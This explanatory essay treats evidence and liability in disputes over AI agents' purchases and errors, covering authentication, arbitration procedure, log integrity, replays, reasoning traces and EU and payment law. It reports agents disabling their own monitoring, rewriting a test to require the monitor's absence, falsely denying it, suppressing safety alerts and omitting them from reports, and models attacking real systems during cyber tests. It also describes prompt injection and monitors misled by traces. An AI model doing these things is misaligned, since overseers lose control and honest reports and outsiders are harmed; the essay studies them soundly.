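The owner's screenshot could be faked without AI, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and capture the result. The American committee's working draft of another rule, 901(c), deals with fakes made by generative AI. A party who calls an exhibit fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft wouldn't cover a screenshot edited by hand, though the committee's other rules on authenticity would still apply.

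The committee has held this draft back because few courts seem to have faced the problem. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey in which only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey can't count fakes that nobody noticed. In one Texas case, fabricated recordings led to a federal indictment, and the rule-makers learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established whether AI made those recordings.

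Experts may not be able to tell whether a file is genuine by examining it. At the committee's meeting on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. The committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of warning signs, including missing metadata (the information stored with a file about its origin), inconsistent times, gaps in the record of who held the file, and a copy offered without the original. As Brinsa points out, most of these concern the file's history rather than its appearance, and someone else may hold the records of that history. The bakery's owner, for example, has only a picture of her conversation, and the company holds the original.

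The company could also call her genuine screenshot a fake. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance for judges, which Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, covers both risks. Under it, judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because deepfake technology exists. In *R. v. Medow*, for example, an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage. Ontario has also been drafting civil rules on the subject, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. In a dispute about an agent, the arbitrator can often skip the argument over whether a screenshot is genuine by asking the company for its own copy of the conversation.

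### What arbitration bodies have published

Most of what arbitration bodies have published about AI concerns how people use it to run or argue a case. In its March 2025 guidance, the American Arbitration Association tells arbitrators to check what AI tools produce and to keep control of their decisions. Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) cover cases in which AI helps make the decision. A 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, covers both arbitrators and parties, and lets arbitrators require a party to disclose any use of AI that might affect the evidence.

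The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines of April 2024 forbid parties and experts to use AI to falsify evidence or mislead the arbitrators. If they do, the arbitrators can strike out the exhibit or make the offender pay more of the costs. Under the guidelines, arbitrators also should not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without telling the parties first.

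None of these documents contains a reliability test like the one in Rule 707. They would help an arbitrator whose own chatbot invented a legal precedent, or who caught the wholesaler forging a log, but they offer little help in weighing a genuine log or a good-faith but possibly mistaken AI analysis of one.

### Testing technical evidence

The IBA Rules provide the most complete procedure for testing expert evidence. Each side may appoint an expert, who must submit a report that describes their instructions, methods and past relationships with the parties and affirms that they genuinely believe their opinions. If the other side asks to question the expert and the expert fails to appear without a good reason, the arbitrators normally disregard the report.

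These rules define an expert as a person or organisation, so an AI system cannot be one. But a party could submit the system's analysis as an ordinary document, without a declaration of independence or anyone to question. To close this loophole, an arbitrator could give such a document little weight unless a person explains how the system produced it.

Human experts also use AI, and may have to when there are thousands of pages of records, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert who used ChatGPT to help write his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. Experts' duty to describe their methods should cover their use of AI, so that the other side's expert can repeat the analysis.

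The arbitrators can order the two sides' experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they still dispute, and why. In the flour case, the experts might agree that the agent read the figure of 11 per cent and disagree only about whether a well-designed agent would have stopped to ask. The arbitrators can then question both experts together, which makes it harder for either to avoid the other's best point.

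If the two experts still disagree widely, the arbitrators can appoint their own expert. Both sides may object to the candidate's qualifications or independence and may later respond to the expert's report. This expert can ask to inspect systems and processes as well as documents, and might rerun the flour order on the same version of the agent. The parties have a right to attend an inspection and to see what the expert receives, so the company will worry about its trade secrets. The arbitrators can address this with confidentiality terms, such as letting the owner's expert examine the model's settings on the company's premises without taking a copy.

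The rules also allow a more secretive procedure in exceptional cases. If the arbitrators have to decide whether a document is too confidential to produce but think they shouldn't see it themselves, an independent expert can read it and report on the objection. If the objection succeeds, the expert doesn't reveal the document's contents to the arbitrators or the other side. This procedure should be used only to decide who may see the document, not to decide the case on evidence that the owner can't answer.

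This is far too expensive for one order of flour. If the experts cost $100,000, that would be more than 170 times the owner's $580, but only a dollar each if split among 100,000 customers with the same complaint. The IBA Rules also require each party to keep the other's documents confidential and use them only in that arbitration, so if the customers have to arbitrate separately, the next one may have to pay experts to find the same defect again.

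### Loose rules or strict ones

Flexible evidence rules help claimants who have no lawyer. Jake Moffatt, for example, could show the tribunal his screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot. Flexibility also lets arbitrators consider new kinds of records before a rules committee has defined "artificial intelligence", which can take years. But it makes results harder to predict, since one arbitrator may trust a vendor's test that another would ignore. Because awards are private, they do little to make such decisions more consistent.

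Strict rules are meant to protect the weaker party from impressive but unreliable evidence, and Horizon is a good argument for them, but they can hurt that party when it is the one offering the evidence. Requiring an expert would protect the bakery's owner from an automated report that the agent "performed within normal parameters". But if she used a $20 chatbot subscription to find the decisive line in a 400-page log, she would then have to pay an expert $3,000 to present it.

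Arbitrators could treat these two uses of AI differently without a new rule. The owner's chatbot has only pointed to a line, which the arbitrator can read and the company can dispute, so its error rate hardly matters. The arbitrator would have to take the conclusion of the company's report on trust, because nobody can check it by reading the log. The arbitrator should ask for the tool's error rates on similar orders and give the owner a fair chance to test the tool before giving the report any weight.

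## What an agent's records can and cannot prove

The decisive line in the bakery agent's 400-page log might be an instruction from the owner, a web page the agent read, a payment, or a sentence the model wrote about its own plans. These differ greatly as evidence. The table lists the main records of the flour order.

| Record | What it can prove | Who usually controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
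| Mandate | The words and limits the owner approved | The agent's seller; the owner may have a copy | It may be the agent's paraphrase of what she said |
| Owner's prompts | What she typed, and when | The agent's seller | They leave out habits and earlier conversations that gave the words their meaning |
| System instructions | The standing orders the seller gave the agent | The agent's seller | The seller may produce the current version instead of that day's |
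| Tool calls and results | What the agent requested and what came back | The agent's seller | A request to buy is not a completed purchase |
| Outputs | What the agent told the owner | Both | "Order complete" may be false or leave out the substitution |
| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote before it acted | The developer; users often see only a summary | The stated reason may not be what drove the action |
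| Model version and settings | Which software made the choice | The developer | One product name may cover several versions |
| Wholesaler's server logs | What reached the wholesaler, and when | The wholesaler | They contain nothing about the owner's instruction |

The company the owner is claiming against controls most of the records she needs, and some of them concern ordinary software rather than the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that normally looks up past orders but gives generic advice when the order system refuses further requests. If the bakery's agent had been refused in the same way, it would never have seen which flour the bakery usually ordered, and an error code in the tool results would explain the purchase.

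The other side's server logs are valuable because the company behind the agent cannot edit them. In September 2026 researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this.

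### Hash chains and signatures

A company could edit its log before a hearing, but a hash chain can make the edit detectable. A hash is a fingerprint like the one the Legal Context Protocol computes for contract terms, and each entry in the chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Stone's ADRP uses SHA-256, whose fingerprints are usually written with 64 characters. The invented fingerprints below are shortened to four.

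| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, owner orders "the usual flour, up to $600" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:03, wholesaler offers flour with 11 per cent protein for $580 | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 10:04, agent accepts | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose an employee of the agent's seller later changes 11 per cent to 13 in entry 2. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes to, say, 51aa. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b940, so anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find the chain is broken.

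The employee could repair the chain by rewriting entry 3 as well, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects the owner only if somebody outside the company has a copy of a fingerprint from the time of the order. If she had received fingerprint 2fd8 that day, she could show that the company's log now ends with a different fingerprint.

Digital signatures make records harder to rewrite. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code for an entry, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If the wholesaler had signed entry 2, the agent's seller could not alter it without invalidating the signature. But if the seller had signed all three entries with its own key, it could rewrite and re-sign them. In ADRP, the parties sign the events they submit. Arbitrators cannot edit the original record, so Stone has them add a signed ruling that takes precedence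 over it.

An intact chain with a trustworthy fingerprint shows that nobody changed the entries after that fingerprint was made. It doesn't show that the entries are true or complete. If the wholesaler had falsely advertised 13 per cent protein, the log would contain an exact copy of the false claim. If the software never recorded the agent's failed attempt to look up past orders, the chain would still be valid.

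Agents can create gaps in the record themselves. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off. The company could still monitor the agent, but not the work it had launched. *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in other internal tests, agents tampered with OpenAI's systems and some tried to conceal their behaviour.

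An agent should therefore be unable to change its own log. Ruan proposes a separate logging service that can add entries but not delete them, with signatures from secure hardware. This seems sensible, but the paper doesn't test the design, and the service can record only what passes through it.

### Running the agent again

A log shows what an agent did once. To estimate how often it would do the same thing, an expert can give the same model the same inputs again. The result may differ, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary, and a number called a seed can make the random choices repeatable. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include such settings and the exact version of the model. Even with the same seed, differences in how servers group their calculations can change the output.

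The web also changes, so if the wholesaler has the usual flour in stock again, the expert needs a saved copy of the page the agent saw. If the agent does something new in the replay, such as asking the wholesaler about protein, the expert has to simulate a reply, because nobody knows what the wholesaler would have answered.

The developer may also have retired the original model, and a replacement's behaviour is poor evidence of how the original would have acted. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, an internal research model attacked systems near its intended target. When Anthropic replayed the incident from a moment just before the attack, the original model almost always went ahead. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 also almost always did, but Claude Mythos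 5.1 did so only about a quarter of the time.

Suppose an expert replays the flour order 100 times on the original version, and the agent accepts the substitute four times. The true rate is then probably between 1 and 10 per cent. This result is consistent with the log, because a mistake with a 4 per cent chance happens in about one order out of 25. It also suggests that the agent can make the mistake without a hacker or a broken server. At a 4 per cent rate, if 100,000 customers placed similar orders, about 4,000 would get the wrong flour.

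Whether four errors in 100 replays make the agent defective depends partly on how well a reasonable alternative would perform. The expert could add an instruction to ask before accepting substitutes and run another 100 replays. If the error disappeared, that would be only weak evidence that the instruction worked, because all four errors would fall in the same set of 100 about one time in eight even if the instruction made no difference. Forty errors in 1,000 replays without the instruction and none in 1,000 with it would be convincing.

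The replays also bear on whether the company could have foreseen the error. At an error rate of 4 per cent, a company that tested 100 orders like this one would have had a 98 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, and one that tested 20 would have had a 56 per cent chance. But the company, unlike the expert, would not have known which order would go wrong, and would have had to think of testing a vague order with a substitute on offer.

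The company might cite the 0.5 per cent error rate from its internal test. If that rate applied to this order, only about one in 600 sets of 100 replays would contain four or more errors, so the agent is probably worse at this order than at the test orders.

Replays are especially useful for comparing causes. Suppose the wholesaler's page contained planted text telling AI agents that the substitute was the customer's usual brand. If the agent accepted the flour in 64 of 100 replays with the text and in 4 of 100 without it, about 60 of those 64 purchases, or 94 per cent, would probably not have happened without the text. That would be strong evidence against whoever planted it.

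### Whether reasoning traces give the real reasons

A reasoning trace seems like a quick way to learn why the model accepted the flour, since the model may have written down its reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in drew on such traces, and asks what an outsider can properly infer from them.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what drove the result. One test is to plant a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and other Anthropic researchers, reasoning models that are now old mentioned the hints they used less than 20 per cent of the time. A stricter test is to edit the trace and see whether the result changes to match. For example, if a driving system's trace is changed from keeping its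 lane to turning right, the car should turn right (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, 2026).

Newer findings on the faithfulness of reasoning traces are mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but also that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that answers often don't depend on the trace, but that they depend on it more for harder problems and in models trained to reason. A trace from a long coding task may therefore be better evidence than one from a simple flour order.

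*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) instead found that its agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The bakery agent might correctly note in its trace that the new flour has less protein, then conclude that it is the usual flour and order it.

Anthropic's experiments are closer to what an adjudicator needs, because they concern agents that had attacked real systems. The models' exercise was to break into a fictional company, and their instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. Researchers returned to particular points in the transcripts, changed the evidence or the trace, and let the models continue.

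| Model and its stated reason for continuing | Change before the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | Signs that it is real | Traces that acknowledged this rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays either way |
| Claude Opus 4.7: the real company is part of the exercise | A registration record for a long-established business | Actions against the company went from 69 to 67 per cent |
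| Claude Opus 4.7: the same | A banner forbidding access | Actions against the company fell to 23 per cent, mostly just reading |
| Research model: the internet is a replica | A statement in its trace that the situation is real | The model backed off in every replay, up from 5.5 per cent |

The stated reasons seem to have mattered for Opus 4.7 and the research model. For Mythos 5, they mattered much less than the trace suggested. It abandoned its plan to upload malicious software only when researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the software in 22 per cent of replays. Someone who read only the three original traces could not have told which stated reasons this test would support.

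The same method could work for the bakery. If the trace records that the agent bought the flour because the owner accepts substitutes, an expert can add a note that she doesn't accept them and replay the order. If the agent still buys the flour, the recorded reason probably wasn't decisive. *Position* (2026) describes this kind of test, in which researchers change whichever factor is identified in the trace as decisive.

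A trace can be useful even if it isn't faithful. For example, if the bakery agent's trace mentions 11 per cent protein, the figure had reached the model, and the company cannot easily argue that the wholesaler hid it.

Using reasoning traces to assign blame could make them less reliable. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' traces during training. It found no clear sign that this made the traces less useful for monitoring, but expects that enough pressure of this kind would. A developer that kept losing cases because of its models' traces would have a reason to train the models to write traces that sound more innocent.

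### An agent as a witness

An adjudicator should treat an agent's account of its own actions as testimony and check it against other evidence. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which an agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its safety monitor to match a reference version. The agent then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the ...".

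According to Zorz, one agent told another never to disable the monitor. The second agent passed the job to a subagent with a looser instruction to keep monitoring "as appropriate", and both treated this as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. The changed code was enough to disprove the denial, whatever had caused it. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

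In a second case, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, a workplace chat service, while searching it. The agent used the instruction as a reason to suppress safety alerts, then reported only that it had sent no messages, omitting the suppressed alerts. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests with planted hints, which models acknowledged more often in their traces than in their visible answers. The tests detected acknowledgments by matching keywords, so the results are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

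When a lawyer questions an agent a month after an incident, the agent usually works from the part of the log the lawyer gives it, so its answer is a new interpretation of the log and not a separate memory. A human witness, by contrast, may remember something that nobody wrote down.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Anthropic interrupted its transcripts at various points to ask the models about their actions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers. That rose to 27 per cent when the question stated that operators would not read the reply. Opus 4.7 said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover it.

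Lawyers for either side could therefore get a helpful quotation by choosing the right question. A confession obtained this way is not much better evidence than a denial. A party that questions the agent should hand over every question and answer, including those from repeated attempts, and the adjudicator should use them mainly to decide what else to check.

### When a developer interprets its own records

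Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models seemed to have attacked real organisations because they believed the organisations were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning.

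The researchers tested the same transcripts further by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. In its trace from the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent of them as coming from real systems.

The difference between the two accounts could affect a victim's claim. According to the July account, the main cause was a misconfigured test, but the September account also raises the question of how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one without some early training on respecting boundaries, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving out that training a mistake. The agent's log would not have contained this information about its training.

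Anthropic's revision is fairly credible because it makes the company look worse. Its more reassuring conclusions, such as the claim that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, need more outside checking. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's quotations and order of events against it. They could also compare the transcript with server logs from the victims and from PyPI, the public software library to which the model uploaded the malicious package. Anthropic first said PyPI took about 90 minutes to remove the package, then corrected this to less than an hour.

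Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic found every incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that included the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. Outsiders also cannot run the unreleased research model or inspect its internal activity. Anthropic relied heavily on AI systems to classify the evidence and could not check all their classifications by hand. It has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks.

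It would be sensible for an adjudicator to read the actions in such a transcript first without the trace, write down what seems wrong, and then read the trace. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions with the trace included and about 50 per cent with it removed. The trace had apparently led the monitor to treat the attack as only a simulation. For the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model acknowledged the harm in its trace.

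### Which records to keep

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent", and the field has no settled standard for the records it needs. Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report after an incident from what it should keep for investigators. The report would include the exact model version, non-sensitive settings, the tools the agent could use, and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a list of changes for each version, and details such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. In serious cases, investigators could get supervised access to the model itself.

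EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the need for more than public information. A malicious email could make the assistant disclose private data without the user doing anything. Nobody can tell from public information whether the assistant failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults might need different repairs.

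The handoff logs that Srinivasan proposes would also need a verifiable identity for each agent, so that a claimant could find the company that built it. She notes that the OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but no law requires companies to use them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells businesses to preserve tool calls and related records after its monitor stops an agent, but only in line with their own data policies.

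Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping more records. A personal assistant's log may contain its user's emails, medical appointments and location, along with messages from people who never agreed to use an agent. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Thirty days is long enough when the user notices a harm quickly, but a user may not notice an unwanted yearly subscription until it renews.

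Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or financial decisions. The company that sells the agent could also give the owner a copy of the log entries about each purchase, with their fingerprints, on the day of the purchase. She would then have evidence even if the company deleted its own copy. This would not help someone like the person on the gym's waitlist, who would not receive a copy and might learn of the harm only after the company had deleted the log.

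Companies also object that system instructions and the code around a model are trade secrets, and that publishing them could help attackers. These are good reasons to limit who sees the records, but not to destroy them. Legal uncertainty may be harder to overcome. Ezell and colleagues warn that companies unsure of their liability may document less, and the researchers' proposals depend largely on companies choosing to keep records that could be used against them.

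## Who must prove what, and who must hand over the records

A company has more reason to keep damaging records if it would lose the case without them. Whether it would lose depends largely on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is insufficient, and the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases the claimant has the burden and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. So a customer who claims a refund from the company that sold her an agent loses if neither side can show what she told the agent to buy.

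### How sure an adjudicator should be

Suppose an adjudicator thinks a claim is good with probability *p*. Awarding the money would be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing it would be a mistake with probability *p*. If a wrongful award costs A and a wrongful refusal costs B, the adjudicator should make the award when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p)A < pB

which rearranges to

p > A/(A + B)

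If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, the usual civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is about 91 per cent.

In the flour dispute, $580 probably matters about as much to the bakery as to the company it is claiming against, so a threshold of 50 per cent seems right. An arbitrator who puts the chance that the agent exceeded its mandate at 55 per cent should rule for the owner, even though 45 out of 100 such rulings will be wrong. The burden of proof is unlikely to decide this dispute, because an arbitrator who has heard how the bakery usually buys flour can nearly always choose the better reading of "usual". It would matter more if the two sides disagreed about whether the owner typed "no substitutes" and nobody had the message.

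Suppose a customer says she told her agent to spend up to $20 on a recipe app and it spent $60. The company that sold her the agent says she asked for the best plan. Wrongly refusing her claim might do three times as much harm as wrongly granting it, because $60 matters more to her than to the company, and refusals give the company no reason to fix the agent. In that case, the threshold for granting her claim is a 25 per cent chance that her account is true.

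If 100 customers make this complaint and each has a 30 per cent chance of being right, refunding them all wrongly pays out $4,200. Refusing them all wrongly withholds $1,800, but if a wrongful refusal is treated as three times as bad as a wrongful refund, this counts as $5,400, so refunding them all is better. If a wrongful refusal were only twice as bad, refusing them all would be better. Courts don't normally adjust the standard of proof case by case in this way, but a platform that writes its own refund policy can. It should also count the false claims that a generous policy attracts, which make wrongful refunds worse.

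### When the respondent holds the evidence

The customer cannot easily reach even 25 per cent if the company has the only copy of her instruction. She may also face several companies with different explanations. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) describes a bad hotel booking where the hotel might blame outdated information from the booking platform, and the platform might blame somebody else. Suppose the evidence gives a 40 per cent chance that the agent's seller was at fault, 35 per cent that the platform was and 25 per cent that the hotel was. If the traveller must prove her case against each company separately, she loses all three claims, although one of them certainly caused her loss.

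A court or arbitrator can order a respondent to disclose its records, but only those that still exist. This works best when the claimant knows what to ask for, but she may not know, for example, that the company keeps a separate list of tool calls. An arbitrator usually needs a court's help to get records from a developer who is not a party to the case.

If a company withholds a log it should have produced, the adjudicator can draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the log would have hurt the company's case. The IBA Rules allow this when a party has no satisfactory explanation for failing to produce a document. The strength of the inference should depend on how much more often companies withhold logs that show a fault than logs that don't. Suppose an arbitrator starts with a 40 per cent chance that the agent was at fault. If companies withhold 80 per cent of the logs that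 show a fault and 20 per cent of those that don't, a missing log raises the chance to about 73 per cent. If the log is missing because the company deletes every log after 30 days, its absence isn't evidence of fault, and the chance stays at 40 per cent.

American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. This rule protects companies with honest deletion policies, but it also lets a company benefit from a policy that happens to delete logs before most customers complain.

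A presumption lets the claimant prove something simpler. For example, if she shows that the agent spent three times as much as she had ever paid for an app, the adjudicator could presume that it exceeded its mandate unless the company proves otherwise. Reversing the burden goes further, because the company has to disprove the claim from the start. In the hotel case, each of the three companies would have to show that it was not at fault, and any that failed would share the bill.

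Reversing the burden of proof gives companies a strong reason to keep logs, but some will lose cases even though they did nothing wrong. A small firm that rents a model from a large developer may be unable to show why the model chose the expensive plan. Reversal is fairest against a company that could have kept the missing record cheaply. In an ordinary purchase, that is usually the company that sold the agent.

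### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted several of these remedies for defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, but it is less clear which directive applies when a developer puts a new model into an agent first sold before that date. Member states must also pass national laws to give the new rules effect. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament.

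The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness. According to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, this includes AI systems and cloud-based software. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, which could include the model, may also be liable. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from one of them and leave that company to pursue the others. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

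A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer's liability stays the same if someone else's actions contributed to the damage, so the maker of a defective agent could not pay less by blaming whoever planted text on a web page. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, perhaps by giving a reckless instruction. The agent's terms of use cannot limit an injured person's rights under the directive.

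The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a 400-page log.

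The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

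The last presumption may help less than it appears to. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in Ireland, where that is already the civil standard. It could matter more in Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced that a claim is true.

A bigger gap is that the directive gives companies a reason to hand over the logs they have, but little reason to keep them. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that routinely deleted its log after 30 days has apparently not breached that duty. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the log could be gone well before they do.

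It also excludes most of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause:

| What a defective agent does | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in a home, so that a pipe bursts | Yes, as damage to property |
| Deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes a company's production database | No; only human beings can claim, and the data are professional |
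| Spends $60 instead of $20 | No; the customer has lost only money |
| Orders flour that ruins a bakery's bread | No; the flour and bread are used only for business |
| Publishes its user's private emails | No, though data protection law may provide compensation |
| Removes a stranger from a gym's waitlist | No, unless this somehow causes an injury or other covered damage |

These exclusions exist because a manufacturer liable for all financial losses, even when it was not at fault, might be impossible to insure. Property damage and injuries are fairly limited, whereas one faulty agent could cause small financial losses to millions of people. But none of those people would have much reason to claim individually. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from the American bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any financial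 losses.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants with claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the directive's purpose as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims over damage caused by AI. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was careless, but the proposal would have made it easier to get the records they needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

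After the agent break-ins of 2026, some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports an October debate in which the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes and should treat AI the same way. She wants a new law to cover testing and development. The product directive probably doesn't cover them, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

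Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, so it is reasonable to ask for some experience of it before adding another law.

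That argument is stronger for preventing harm than for compensating it, because fines under the Act don't go to the people harmed. The Act may help some claimants indirectly, since breaking one of its safety rules could trigger the product directive's presumption of a defect. That presumption doesn't help people who have lost only money. They must rely on national law, and disclosure rules vary by country.

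### What a bank has to show

Most people who lose $60 will complain to their bank before they consider going to court. In a chargeback, the bank that issued the customer's card credits her account and claims the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant.

American law requires banks to reimburse most unauthorised payments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, the customer typically pays $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards if she gives adequate notice, though many banks charge her nothing. The merchant usually bears the loss in the end unless it can show that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated.

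The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, govern debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* explains that if a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised. The bank can't reject the claim without a reasonable investigation, which includes checking its own records.

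The narrow meaning of "unauthorised" limits how much this apparent reversal of the burden helps claimants. The definition in OBA's *Reg E FAQs* requires that someone other than the customer started the transfer without actual authority, and that the customer received no benefit. Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures* adds that if the customer gave that person her card or login, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised until she has told the bank that the permission is over.

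According to America's Credit Unions' *Unauthorized Transactions and Error Resolution Procedures*, if a parent lets a child use a debit card and the child spends more than the parent expected, the payment is still authorised. An agent that spends $60 instead of $20 looks much the same, and the law firm Goodwin reads the rule that way in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. The bank could therefore meet its burden by proving only that the customer gave the agent her card, not what she told it to buy.

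The result depends on how she paid:

| Payment | When it counts as authorised | What happens if the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer debit card or transfer | The customer gave the agent access and has not told the bank that it has ended | The bank probably owes her nothing |
| US consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The payment is arguably authorised, but she can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed |
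| US business payment order, or any wire transfer | The bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer is generally bound, even if nobody authorised the payment |
| UK consumer payment | The customer consented in the agreed form, usually with a PIN or fingerprint | She is ordinarily bound, though the bank must prove that she was properly authenticated |

The first three rows follow Goodwin's account, and the UK rule comes from Oxford Law Blogs (2026). It is odd that the customer's rights against a recipe app depend on which card her agent used, but the rules predate agents and serve different purposes.

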